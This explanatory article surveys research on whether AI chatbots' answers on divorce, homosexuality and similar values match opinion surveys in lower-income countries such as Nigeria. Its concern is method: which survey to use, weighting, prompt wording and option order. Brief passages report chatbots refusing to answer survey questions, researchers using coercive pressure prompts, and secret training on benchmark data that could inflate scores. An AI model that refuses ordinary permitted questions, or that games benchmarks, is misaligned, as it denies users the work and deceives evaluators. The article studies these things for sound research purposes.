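# How closely AI chatbots match public opinion in lower-income countries

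## What it means for a chatbot to match a country's opinion

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about religion, family, sexuality and politics, and the chatbots usually answer. Researchers have compared those answers with opinion surveys from different countries and found that they are closer to public opinion in some countries than in others. Measuring this closeness takes care because "matching a country's opinion" can mean several things.

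Interviewers for the World Values Survey, the international survey that most of this research uses as its human benchmark, ask people to rate homosexuality on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". By that count, 81% of Swedes, 44% of Americans and 2% of Nigerians consider homosexuality justifiable, so a chatbot that answers 9 agrees with most Swedes and very few Nigerians.

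A chatbot's answer can be close to public opinion in one country and far from it in another. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two small models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered at the affirmative end of the scale every time they were asked, in four languages, whether the law should recognise same-sex marriage. In Pew Research Center surveys, 92% of Swedes favour legal same-sex marriage, compared with 2% of Nigerians. Chatbots do not always lean liberal. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that PaLM, an older Google model, tended towards "not justifiable" when asked whether abortion is ever justifiable. That answer was close to American opinion but far from both Dutch and Nigerian opinion, presumably because it was stricter than most Dutch views and more permissive than most Nigerian ones.

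### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers build it in two broad stages.

In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts enormous amounts of text well. Much of what people write about divorce, for example, expresses an opinion, so a model that predicts such writing well has learned which opinions are common and what tends to appear alongside them, even though nobody has told it at this stage whether divorce is acceptable. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, call the result "a statistical prior over human opinions", meaning a starting estimate of what people tend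 to think.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its attempts, and train it towards the replies that score well, often using written rules for what makes a good reply. As Liu and colleagues point out, the ratings reflect the raters' opinions. Both stages therefore shape a chatbot's reply about divorce, and a user who sees only the reply cannot tell how much each contributed.

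The user's prompt can also change a chatbot's answer, because the model calculates every word from the text before it.

### Default answers, simulated answers and adaptation

A chatbot's *default answer* is its reply to a question, such as whether divorce can be justified, when the user gives no hint of where they live or what they believe. A *simulated answer* is its reply when asked how people in a particular country, such as Nigeria, would answer. Simulated answers can be checked in a way that default answers cannot. In King's College London's figures, 5% of Nigerians call divorce justifiable, so a model that estimates 40% is wrong. *Adaptation* means that when a user mentions being Nigerian and then asks for the chatbot's own view, the reply moves towards what Nigerians think. People disagree about whether chatbots should adapt in this way.

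Knowing an opinion, holding it and deferring to it are separate in people, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model that does one to do the others. For example, a Swedish sociologist who has spent her career studying Nigeria could predict the results of a Nigerian survey very well and share almost none of the views in it. She might or might not talk about divorce differently after hearing that her dinner guest comes from Lagos.

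In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for thirteen combinations of country and language, among them Egypt, India, Kenya and the United States. For Kenya, the prompt either opened with "I am from Kenya", told the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, or asked how someone from Kenya would answer. They measured the gap between the model's answer and the public's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted it from the gap for the model's plain English answer.

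Without any mention of a country, GPT-5.4's answers differed from public opinion by about 0.34 on average. Mentioning the user's country shifted its answers by 0.166 on average but reduced the gap by only 0.007. Asking it to play a person from the country reduced the gap by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it by 0.073. Mentioning the country moved Qwen3's answers slightly further from public opinion, while asking for a prediction brought them closer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, all three prompts reduced the gap by nearly the same small amount (0.018 or 0.019). A model's accurate prediction of Kenyan opinion is therefore weak evidence of what it will tell a Kenyan who asks for advice.

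Some of the gap between a model's answers and a country's opinion was unavoidable, because each model had to pick a single option, while people in any country choose different ones. This is partly why even GPT-5.4's best result left a gap of 0.27, which looks poor for a forecast.

### A public is a spread of answers

In 2018, interviewers asked 1,200 Egyptians whether divorce can be justified. On the response scale, 20% chose 1, meaning "never", 19% chose 5, and 8% chose 10, according to the raw counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Egyptian data. Because the answers vary so much, a chatbot has to match the *opinion distribution*, the share of people who choose each option, rather than a single Egyptian view. Researchers can get a distribution from a chatbot by asking it the question repeatedly or having it state percentages.

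A country's average answer can be very misleading. The 2017 American answers on homosexuality in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) cluster at both ends of the scale, with 35% choosing 10 and 17% choosing 1, while another 17% chose 5. The mean of the raw answers is about 6.5. A chatbot that always answered 6 or 7 would nearly match that average but agree with only about one American in twelve.

How much people in a country disagree depends on the topic. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), which covers 25 countries surveyed in 2025, reports that 96% of Nigerians call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so a single answer represents the country fairly well on that question. But 55% say the same about divorce, so a chatbot that condemned divorce every time would misrepresent almost half of Nigerian adults.

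National figures often hide divisions within a country, such as those by sex or education. Greek men are twice as likely as Greek women to call homosexuality wrong (40% against 20%), and in Mexico 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana use, against 39% of those with one. Opinion also changes over time. The share of Kenyans who think divorce is wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. A model could therefore match Kenyan opinion from 2013 closely but be far from current opinion.

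### Lower-income does not mean conservative

Each July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per head, which is roughly the average yearly income of a country's residents. Lower-income countries are those in the bottom two groups. According to Our World in Data, low-income countries are currently those with $1,175 or less per head in 2025, and lower-middle-income countries are those with $1,176 to $4,635. Upper-middle-income countries go up to $14,375, and high-income countries are above that.

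Countries sometimes change income groups for reasons that have little to do with how people live. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Viet Nam and Micronesia all moved up to the upper-middle group in July 2026. Jordan moved up mainly because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought. A study that groups countries by income will now put Jordan in a different group from a study done a year earlier, even though the revision did not change Jordanians' opinions.

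Income and social attitudes are related on average. Pew Research Center (2020) found that national wealth correlated strongly with acceptance of homosexuality across 34 countries. But the exceptions are large enough to matter, as these shares from King's College London interviews conducted between 2017 and 2021 show.

| Country | Income group, 2026–27 | Divorce is justifiable | Homosexuality is justifiable |
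|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Morocco | Lower-middle | 33% | 6% |
| South Korea | High | 11% | 3% |
| Poland | High | 28% | 22% |
| Sweden | High | 79% | 81% |

Moroccans are three times as likely as South Koreans to accept divorce, and a little more likely than Poles. Poles are much more likely than Moroccans to accept homosexuality, and South Korea again ranks near the bottom. Bolivia, a lower-middle-income country, is also more accepting than some richer countries. In the survey figures that Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality* collects, 55% of Bolivians put homosexuality at the "not justifiable" end of the scale, compared with 75% of people in high-income Romania.

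If a chatbot's answers are far from Nigerian opinion, Nigeria's poverty is only one possible explanation. Religion is another, and researchers couldn't separate the two by comparing only Nigeria and Sweden, because the countries differ in both.

### WEIRD societies and the two axes of the values map

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. They have studied these societies most, and chatbots' answers tend to resemble those of people who live in them. A country can have some of these five properties without the others. South Korea has all of them except being Western, and its answers on divorce are far closer to Iran's (8%) than to Sweden's.

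The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a finer measure, a cultural map based on ten of the survey's indicators, including national pride, the qualities people want children to learn, and the goals they think their country should put first. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) summarizes this axis as how much importance people place on religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other axis runs from survival values, a concern with economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

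The two questions in the table belong to different axes. *Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) associates acceptance of divorce with the secular end of the first axis and tolerance of different sexual orientations with the self-expression end of the second. A country's public can be far along one axis and not the other, which helps somewhat in understanding Morocco.

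To place a country on the map, researchers put the answers to each indicator on a common scale and average them into one score per axis. They can do the same with a model's answers, and Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4's default answers put it closest to Andorra and Finland. Because the map reduces a whole public to a single point, it hides how divided that public is. A country split evenly between 1 and 10 on a question has the same average as one where half the people say 5 and half say 6.

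### Agreeing with a country and thinking well of it

What a chatbot says about a country is a separate question from whether it matches opinion there. The best-known evidence comes from *The silicon gaze*, an audit of ChatGPT by Kerche, Zook and Graham, researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of Kentucky. Between March and May 2025 they sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, in the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and instructed it to pick one. The queries covered 311 comparisons, on subjects including safety, bread, beauty and intelligence, though not every comparison was made for every kind of place.

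For countries, the audit covered every possible pair from its list of 197, with two queries per pair that named the countries in opposite orders. A single comparison of all the countries therefore took 38,612 queries. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose it neither time, and otherwise scored nothing.

When asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top category and most of Africa in the lowest, with Chad last. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* describes the same pattern across the comparisons generally, with the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia ranking high and much of Africa and the Middle East ranking low.

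This is good evidence that the model attaches flattering words to rich places, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers match anyone's opinions, because Kerche and colleagues never compared them with what people in those countries believe. A model could rank Nigerians near the bottom for intelligence and still report accurately how few of them accept divorce. A model that praises Nigeria could also give Nigerian users marriage advice that most of them would reject.

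Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice also makes the audit a poor guide to ordinary conversation. When they asked ChatGPT through its normal interface which country is the best in the world, it declined to name one and listed leading countries under several criteria. All of those countries were high-income, and most were Western.

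## Choosing the human survey to compare with

Unlike the audit by Kerche and colleagues, a study of whether a chatbot agrees with Nigerians needs data on what Nigerians think. In practice, that means using an existing survey. The choice of survey affects which countries a study can include, how old the human answers are and which disagreements show up.

### The main surveys

The usual benchmark is the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). It contains answers from 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page of GESIS, a German social science archive. The wave officially ran from 2017 to 2022, although the Indian interviews took place in June and July 2023. Liu and colleagues explain that translators prepare the questionnaire in every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language.

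The Integrated Values Surveys, which Tao and colleagues used to place GPT-4 on the cultural map, combine the WVS with its sister project, the European Values Study. The combined file holds 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories, going back to 1981, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Only 92 of the 118 took part in the latest round, so the newest answers for at least 26 come from an earlier round.

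The European Social Survey is more recent, but none of its countries is lower-income. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the survey's eleventh round to test ten chatbots, partly because so many earlier studies had relied on the WVS.

Pew Research Center asks fewer questions about values than the WVS, but its 2025 survey gives much newer figures for Nigeria. The Gallup World Poll reaches the most countries each year, but its questions are mainly about how people's lives are going and much less about what they consider right or wrong. Afrobarometer, Arab Barometer and Latinobarómetro concentrate on democracy, government and the economy, with some questions on religion, gender and tolerance.

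| Survey | Where | When | People per country | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS wave 7 | 66 countries and territories | 2017–2023 | About 1,470 on average | First languages of at least 15% of the population |
| Integrated Values Surveys | 118 countries and territories | 1981–2022 | Varies | As in the original surveys |
| European Social Survey, round 11 | 29 European countries and Israel | 2023–2024 | About 1,670 on average | Main national and minority languages |
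| Pew global surveys | 25 countries in 2025 | Most years | Usually about 1,000 | Main national languages |
| Gallup World Poll | Over 140 countries | Yearly since 2005 | About 1,000 | Main national languages |
| Afrobarometer | Nearly 40 African countries | In rounds since 1999 | Usually 1,200 or 2,400 | Respondent's choice of the main local languages |
| Arab Barometer | Middle East and North Africa | In waves since 2006 | Usually 1,200 or more | Mainly Arabic |
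| Latinobarómetro | About 18 countries in Latin America | Most years since 1995 | 1,000 to 1,200 | Spanish and Portuguese |

### Which lower-income countries are missing

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS) covers 16 of the world's roughly 70 lower-income countries: Bangladesh, Bolivia, Egypt, India, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Lebanon, Morocco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Tunisia, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe. The World Bank's list for 2025–26 classed 19 of the survey's 66 places as lower-middle-income and none as low-income, but Jordan, the Philippines and Viet Nam have since moved up a group. Ethiopia also took part, but the Bank had temporarily left it unclassified.

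The largest lower-income countries missing from wave 7 are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, Sudan, Uganda and Afghanistan. The wave includes only four of the 48 countries on the World Bank's list for Sub-Saharan Africa. When a study based on this wave reports a result for "poorer countries", the result therefore covers only a few lower-middle-income ones, and we can only guess whether it also holds for Chad or Mozambique.

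Afrobarometer could fill part of this gap, since it has surveyed Tanzania, Uganda, Sudan and Ghana. Researchers seem to have rarely used it to test chatbots. Wightman and colleagues review earlier tests and name none that used Afrobarometer, Arab Barometer or Latinobarómetro. Such tests may exist, but the published evidence on African publics relies heavily on the WVS and Pew.

An eighth wave of the WVS began in January 2024, and its organisers hope to reach more than 80 countries. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) listed Bangladesh, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Pakistan among the countries where interviews were under way or due to start soon. The data do not appear to be public yet, since the download menu on World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page still ended at wave 7 in July 2026.

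### Four problems with the human answers

Comparing countries only makes sense if people in each one understand a question the same way. Survey researchers call this *measurement invariance*, and they test for it when they combine several questions into one scale. Suppose a scale of traditional values uses questions about God, obedience, national pride and abortion. *Configural* invariance means that answers to these questions are correlated in every country. *Metric* invariance means that each question is also equally strongly related to the underlying attitude in every country. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that the WVS value scales lack both, except among advanced post-industrial democracies.

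If the critics are right, a country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map means least for lower-income countries. Welzel and Inglehart replied that a national average can be valid even when individuals' answers don't correlate with one another, as long as it predicts what it should, such as how democratic the country is. Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by comparing one question at a time, but people can still understand the same question differently. WVS interviewers ask how important it is to live in a democracy, and they also ask whether it is essential to democracy that religious authorities interpret the laws. Two people can both answer 10 out of 10 to the first question and have very different governments in mind.

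Some people are also afraid to answer openly. Nigerian law punishes same-sex marriage with up to 14 years in prison, so a Nigerian who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality has good reason not to tell an interviewer. The true share who accept it may be higher than the survey's 2%, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher. According to GESIS's list of interview methods, interviewers met people in person in all 19 of the lower-middle-income countries, whereas Americans answered online or by phone and Australians by post. Americans may have been franker partly because no one was watching. This would make a liberal chatbot look further from Nigerian opinion, relative to American opinion, than it really is.

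People can also refuse to answer. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because at least one chatbot would not answer them, and four of them were among those that human respondents most often left blank. The comparison therefore lacks both chatbot and human answers to some of the most sensitive questions.

The third problem is that the survey data is old. Interviewers finished in Nigeria in January 2018, in Egypt that July, in Bangladesh that December, and in Myanmar in March 2020, less than a year before the military coup. If opinion changed as fast as Kenyan views on divorce have since 2013, an eight-year-old figure would be off by about 19 points, and a chatbot that matched current opinion perfectly would appear to be wrong.

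Finally, the survey's results may be in the model's training data. The WVS has published its questions and findings for decades, and Wightman and colleagues think it highly likely that current models have memorised some of them. A model trained on the tables can reproduce the low share of Nigerians who accept divorce from memory instead of inferring it. This is mainly a problem for tests of simulated answers, because a good score may be weak evidence of how well the model would do on topics that no survey covers. The effect on default answers is harder to predict, since a model can memorise an opinion without expressing it.

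Researchers sometimes train models on survey answers deliberately. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on WVS wave 7 answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, and then tested them against other respondents in the same wave. They did this openly, as an experiment. A company that keeps its training data secret could do the same, and outsiders would see only that its chatbot did unusually well on the WVS.

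Chatbots may have been trained on a survey's published results. Switching to the European Social Survey does not fully solve this problem, because its results are public too. Testing chatbots on new, unpublished results would work better. National investigators for wave 8 of the World Values Survey could do this, because they receive the answers before the public does. Many of the questions would still be in the training data, though, because they date back to earlier waves.

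### Sampling weights

A sample rarely matches the population exactly, so researchers correct for this by counting some respondents more heavily than others. Suppose 700 of 1,000 respondents live in cities, but only half the country's people do. If 30% of city dwellers and 10% of villagers accept divorce, the raw figure is 24%. Giving each group half the total weight lowers it to 20%, the correct figure for the country.

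Design weights correct for people's unequal chances of selection. Post-stratification weights, as in the example, make the sample match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Population weights scale each country's sample up to its population, which matters only when a researcher pools countries. For example, in IHSN's entry for the Romanian WVS data, all 1,257 respondents have the same population weight of about 15,585, so applying it changes none of the Romanian percentages.

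Wightman and colleagues used post-stratification weights where they could and left out population weights so that large countries would not dominate the results. The formula in Liu and colleagues' study uses unweighted counts of the people who chose each option. Omitting post-stratification weights makes little difference in a well-drawn sample, but it could matter in a country where city dwellers and villagers disagree sharply and interviewers reached too many of one group.

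Weighting does not remove the random error that comes from surveying a sample. With 1,200 respondents chosen at random, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points either way. The real margin is usually wider because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours, who tend to resemble one another. The World Values Survey therefore set its target for large countries as an "effective" sample of 1,500, meaning one as informative as 1,500 people picked independently.

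### Selecting the questions

Many survey questions make no sense when the respondent is a chatbot. Liu and colleagues began with the 259 questions in wave 7 and kept 144. They removed:

- questions that are not ordinary multiple choice, such as the list from which people pick up to five qualities that children should learn
- questions about personal experience, such as those that begin "In the last 12 months"
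- questions whose wording changes by country, such as one that mentions "churches", because the wording could tell the model which country it was
- factual questions, such as which country lacks a permanent seat on the UN Security Council
- questions that assume a nationality, such as how risky it is to take a bribe "in this country"

This filter is sensible for default answers, but it excludes useful questions, such as those about the qualities people want in children. These questions are among the indicators behind the cultural map and provide some of the best evidence on obedience and religious upbringing. The filter is stricter than it needs to be for simulated answers, because a chatbot can estimate how many Nigerians have gone without food even though it has never experienced this itself.

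The 144 remaining questions also vary greatly in how much they reveal. One is about how important family is, and large majorities almost everywhere call it very important, so a chatbot that gives the same answer will be close to nearly every public on that question. An average that includes many such questions can hide a large disagreement about divorce or homosexuality, so it is safer to report each topic separately.

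Wightman and colleagues found that the choice of questions changed their conclusions. When they used all the questions on values and opinions that every chatbot had answered, a respondent's country predicted how well the chatbots matched that person at least as well as 15 social characteristics combined. When they used only 21 questions about abstract personal values, country mattered much less for most of the chatbots. They do not consider either set more correct. But researchers who pick questions after seeing the chatbot's answers can get almost any result, so they should settle the list beforehand.

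Anyone who wants to follow opinion over time has fewer questions to choose from. Liu and colleagues found 75 suitable questions that appeared in all of the last three waves, and only 48 that appeared in all of the last four.

### A worked choice for Nigeria

WVS wave 7 is the best starting point for comparing a chatbot's default answers on family, religion, sexuality and authority with the views of Nigerian adults. Despite its age, it has plenty of questions on all four subjects, and each respondent's answers are free to download.

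About 30 questions would be enough. On family and sexuality, the company could use the survey's questions on whether divorce, abortion, homosexuality, sex before marriage and wife-beating are ever justifiable, and whether men make better political leaders or have more right to scarce jobs. It could add questions on the importance of God, respect for authority and army rule. The list of children's qualities is worth restoring, with each quality as a separate yes-or-no question. Someone should first check that interviewers asked all of these questions in Nigeria, because some countries' data lack answers to some questions.

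The company should then calculate the Nigerian percentages using that country's weights and look at Muslims and Christians separately. Each group makes up roughly half the population, so a sample of about 1,200 would give each a margin of error of at least 4 points. GESIS lists Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba as the interview languages. People who grew up speaking Tiv or Kanuri would have had to answer in a second language, and the sample may represent them less well.

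Newer surveys can show whether the old figures still hold. Pew's 2025 survey covers divorce and homosexuality, while Afrobarometer covers democracy and tolerance of different kinds of neighbours. Their results should stay out of the main average because the questions differ. Only 5% of Nigerians call divorce justifiable in the WVS, but 45% in Pew's survey do not call it morally unacceptable. Opinion may have softened, but both figures could also be accurate for the same year, since many people might choose a middle number on a ten-point scale and still not call divorce morally unacceptable.

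Bangladesh has fewer surveys to choose from. Its wave 7 interviews were conducted in Bengali in December 2018, and none of the three regional barometers covers the country. A company there could use the same list of questions, but it would have fewer ways to check the answers until the wave 8 data come out.

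## Getting an answer from the model that can be trusted

Once the company in Nigeria has chosen its questions, small decisions about how it asks a chatbot can change the result. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The model agreed when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement and disagreed when asked for its "view".

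### Five ways to get an opinion

The simplest method is a forced choice, in which the researcher gives the model the survey's scale and tells it to reply with only a number. This takes one request, and the reply is easy to compare with survey data. But the instruction rules out replies that a user might well have received without it, such as an account of both sides, and a single number can't show how often the model would have picked another.

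Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the replies. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 a model nearly always picks the likeliest word, so repeating the question reveals little. At ordinary settings the method works but requires many replies. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models and needed about 100 replies for a stable comparison of average answers, and several hundred to compare whole distributions. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

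Daryani and colleagues decided against repeated sampling because variation between a model's replies may not resemble variation between people. That is a good reason to avoid repeated sampling when the model is simulating people's answers. But the variation is worth measuring for the model's default answers, since each user receives one of those replies.

A third method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer labels before it writes anything, so that one call yields a whole distribution. However, commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, and Liu and colleagues rejected the method partly because the probabilities are poorly calibrated. The method also works poorly for models that tend to begin with "As an AI", because they give every label a low probability and the researcher ends up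 comparing replies that the model would hardly ever produce.

Liu and colleagues showed each model five worked examples, then had it state a percentage for each answer option, such as 31% for option 1 and 4% for option 2. They relied on an earlier comparison by Meister and colleagues, in which stated percentages did better than next-word probabilities or repeated answers. Daryani and colleagues also used this method, averaging ten replies per question. They cite correlations above 0.96 between results from different wordings.

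If a prompt asks for percentages without naming a country, it is hard to know what the percentages describe. The model may be estimating how people in general would answer, which is closer to a simulated answer than to a default one. Someone who asks a chatbot about divorce will not see that estimate.

Finally, researchers can let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. This is closest to ordinary use but takes the most work. Wightman and colleagues wrote rules for extracting answers, checked them by hand on 127 replies that were more than just a number, and found that the rules were right 97.6% of the time. Replies that argue both sides are harder to handle, because most survey scales have no place for them.

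*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues compared next-word probabilities, the probabilities of whole answers, and free text, and found that small changes to the prompt affected the results of all three.

### Forced and open answers in 2024

Röttger and colleagues studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

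When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, all ten of their models often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model, a small one from Mistral, gave one only 75.8% of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions, 63 presented both sides, and only six refused to provide any answer. The researchers also tried prompts that put pressure on the model to choose. One said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with these prompts, but GPT-4 almost never did.

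They then tried ten nearly identical wordings on GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Next, they asked the two models to take a clear stance in a blog post, podcast or similar piece. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in these pieces. No statement shifted from mostly disagree to mostly agree. Most changes on the social questions were in a libertarian direction, so the multiple-choice test made these two models look less permissive than they were in their writing.

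These models are long out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. But both models landed in the test's "libertarian left" quarter under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced-choice tests on similar grounds, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across many questionnaires. A forced choice may therefore be good enough to show which way a model leans, but not how far.

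### "Randomness, Not Representation"

The best-known criticism of this research came a year later. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether a model's agreement with a culture is stable, whether it extends from one topic to others, and whether prompts can control it.

A test of stability used 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan. It reversed the order of the answer scale and asked for either a number or the text of an option. Neither change affects what the question means, but the resulting shifts, on a scale from 0 to 1, were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

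This is a serious problem when judging whether a model is closer to French or German opinion, but it matters less for the largest disagreements. The 0.114 figure covers all 180 questions, and countries differ by far more than that on homosexuality. Even a shift of 0.2 would move an answer by less than two points on a ten-point scale, so a chatbot that answers 9 would still be far from most Nigerians.

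Khan and colleagues also looked for models' preferences without asking about values directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to rate their preferences among the applicants. The preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale and with whether the model was told to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Asking for a rationale before the rating had some of the largest effects, particularly on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, but almost none on preferences about hierarchy.

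On the second question, they grouped countries by only a few of the six cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those from all six. With few dimensions, the match was hardly better than chance. The same was true of human survey data, so this is a reason to ask about many topics rather than a weakness specific to language models.

Prompts that told the models to answer as people from particular countries also did badly. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With prompts optimised by software, the ratio was 1.94. As in the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, part of the distance from human answers was unavoidable because each model had to pick a single option.

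Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. Its answers produced a ranking of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking came largely from the question format. That seems right if the concern is what GPT-4o would tell a user who asks. But some software forces a model to choose, for example when it ranks applicants, and there the hidden ranking could matter. Their paper does not dismiss surveys of models altogether. It recommends that researchers publish their plans before testing and try to break their own results.

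### Which changes matter most

The order of the answer options may affect a model's answer more than the wording of the question does. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models several versions of each question and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. On questions about opinions and values, models did so 93% of the time when the researchers swapped in synonyms, 89% when they rephrased the instruction, 74% when they changed the layout and only 33% when they reordered the options.

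The last figure may be too low. Kamal and colleagues say they converted new labels back to the original options, but they don't say they did this after reordering the options. Without that step, a model that consistently chose "agree" would look inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from A to C. This explanation is more plausible because the share was just 49% even for factual questions.

Other evidence still points to a real effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small Microsoft model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remedy was to use the reversed scale in half the calls and convert those answers back.

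The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, can also affect its answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models under 30 system prompts. The prompts differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. Changing the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved a small Qwen model by only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality under 25 of the 29 alternative prompts.

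Nguyen and Ahmad found that this noise was larger than the differences between models in 42% of the cases they could measure. Many published rankings of models are therefore unreliable. The noise is still no reason to think that the models might resemble Nigeria, because all ten that the researchers could place on the map fell in its self-expression half.

A model's answers can also vary with the language of the question. When Liu and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, DeepSeek-V3's closeness to Chinese opinion rose from 0.795 to 0.847 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Switching to German barely changed GPT-5's closeness to German opinion. An English test can therefore be a poor guide to what a Hausa speaker will read. But translating the questions is risky, because a mistranslated question measures something else. *Measuring the Machine* kept to English for this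 reason, while Libovický had native speakers correct machine translations against the survey's official ones.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can bring its answers closer to public opinion or move them further away. Libovický asked a small Mistral model to justify each answer before giving it and compared the answers with American opinion. Justification reduced the average squared difference from 0.041 to 0.022 when the model sampled its words normally, but raised it from 0.094 to 0.188 when the model always took the most likely word. The same model could thus appear fairly close to Americans or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians, whose difference is 0.069.

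### More calls or more versions?

Didenko and colleagues found partial support for these tests. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action, and counted how often each model chose the more secular or more emancipative one. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the topic, language, temperature or role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, but some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

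The scores were much less stable. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but only 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. A test of moral verdicts could therefore mislead a company about how its shopping assistant will behave.

This study also shows the limits of repeating a question. Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0, and a typical model repeated itself in about 99.5% of calls, so thousands of replies per model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. They kept the options in a fixed order, with the secular or emancipative choice second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that favoured second options would have looked more liberal in every condition, and a stable ranking would not have revealed the error.

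Extra calls with the same prompt are useful at normal temperature, where they show the range of replies that users might get. Once there are enough calls to show that range, it is better to spend the rest of the budget on different wordings and option orders, because repeating a biased prompt does not reduce its bias.

### Refusals

Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times without a system prompt. Mistral Large refused or gave an unusable answer in 0.8% of calls, GPT-5.5 in 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20.8%. They dropped eight questions because of refusals, mostly ones about controversial subjects or particular institutions. Dropping questions that one model refuses can change another model's score. Without the eight questions, GPT-5.5's average agreement with Europeans fell from 0.607 to 0.581 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4.7's was almost unchanged.

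The missing answers are concentrated in certain questions, including some on which countries differ most. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, a small Llama model refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride.

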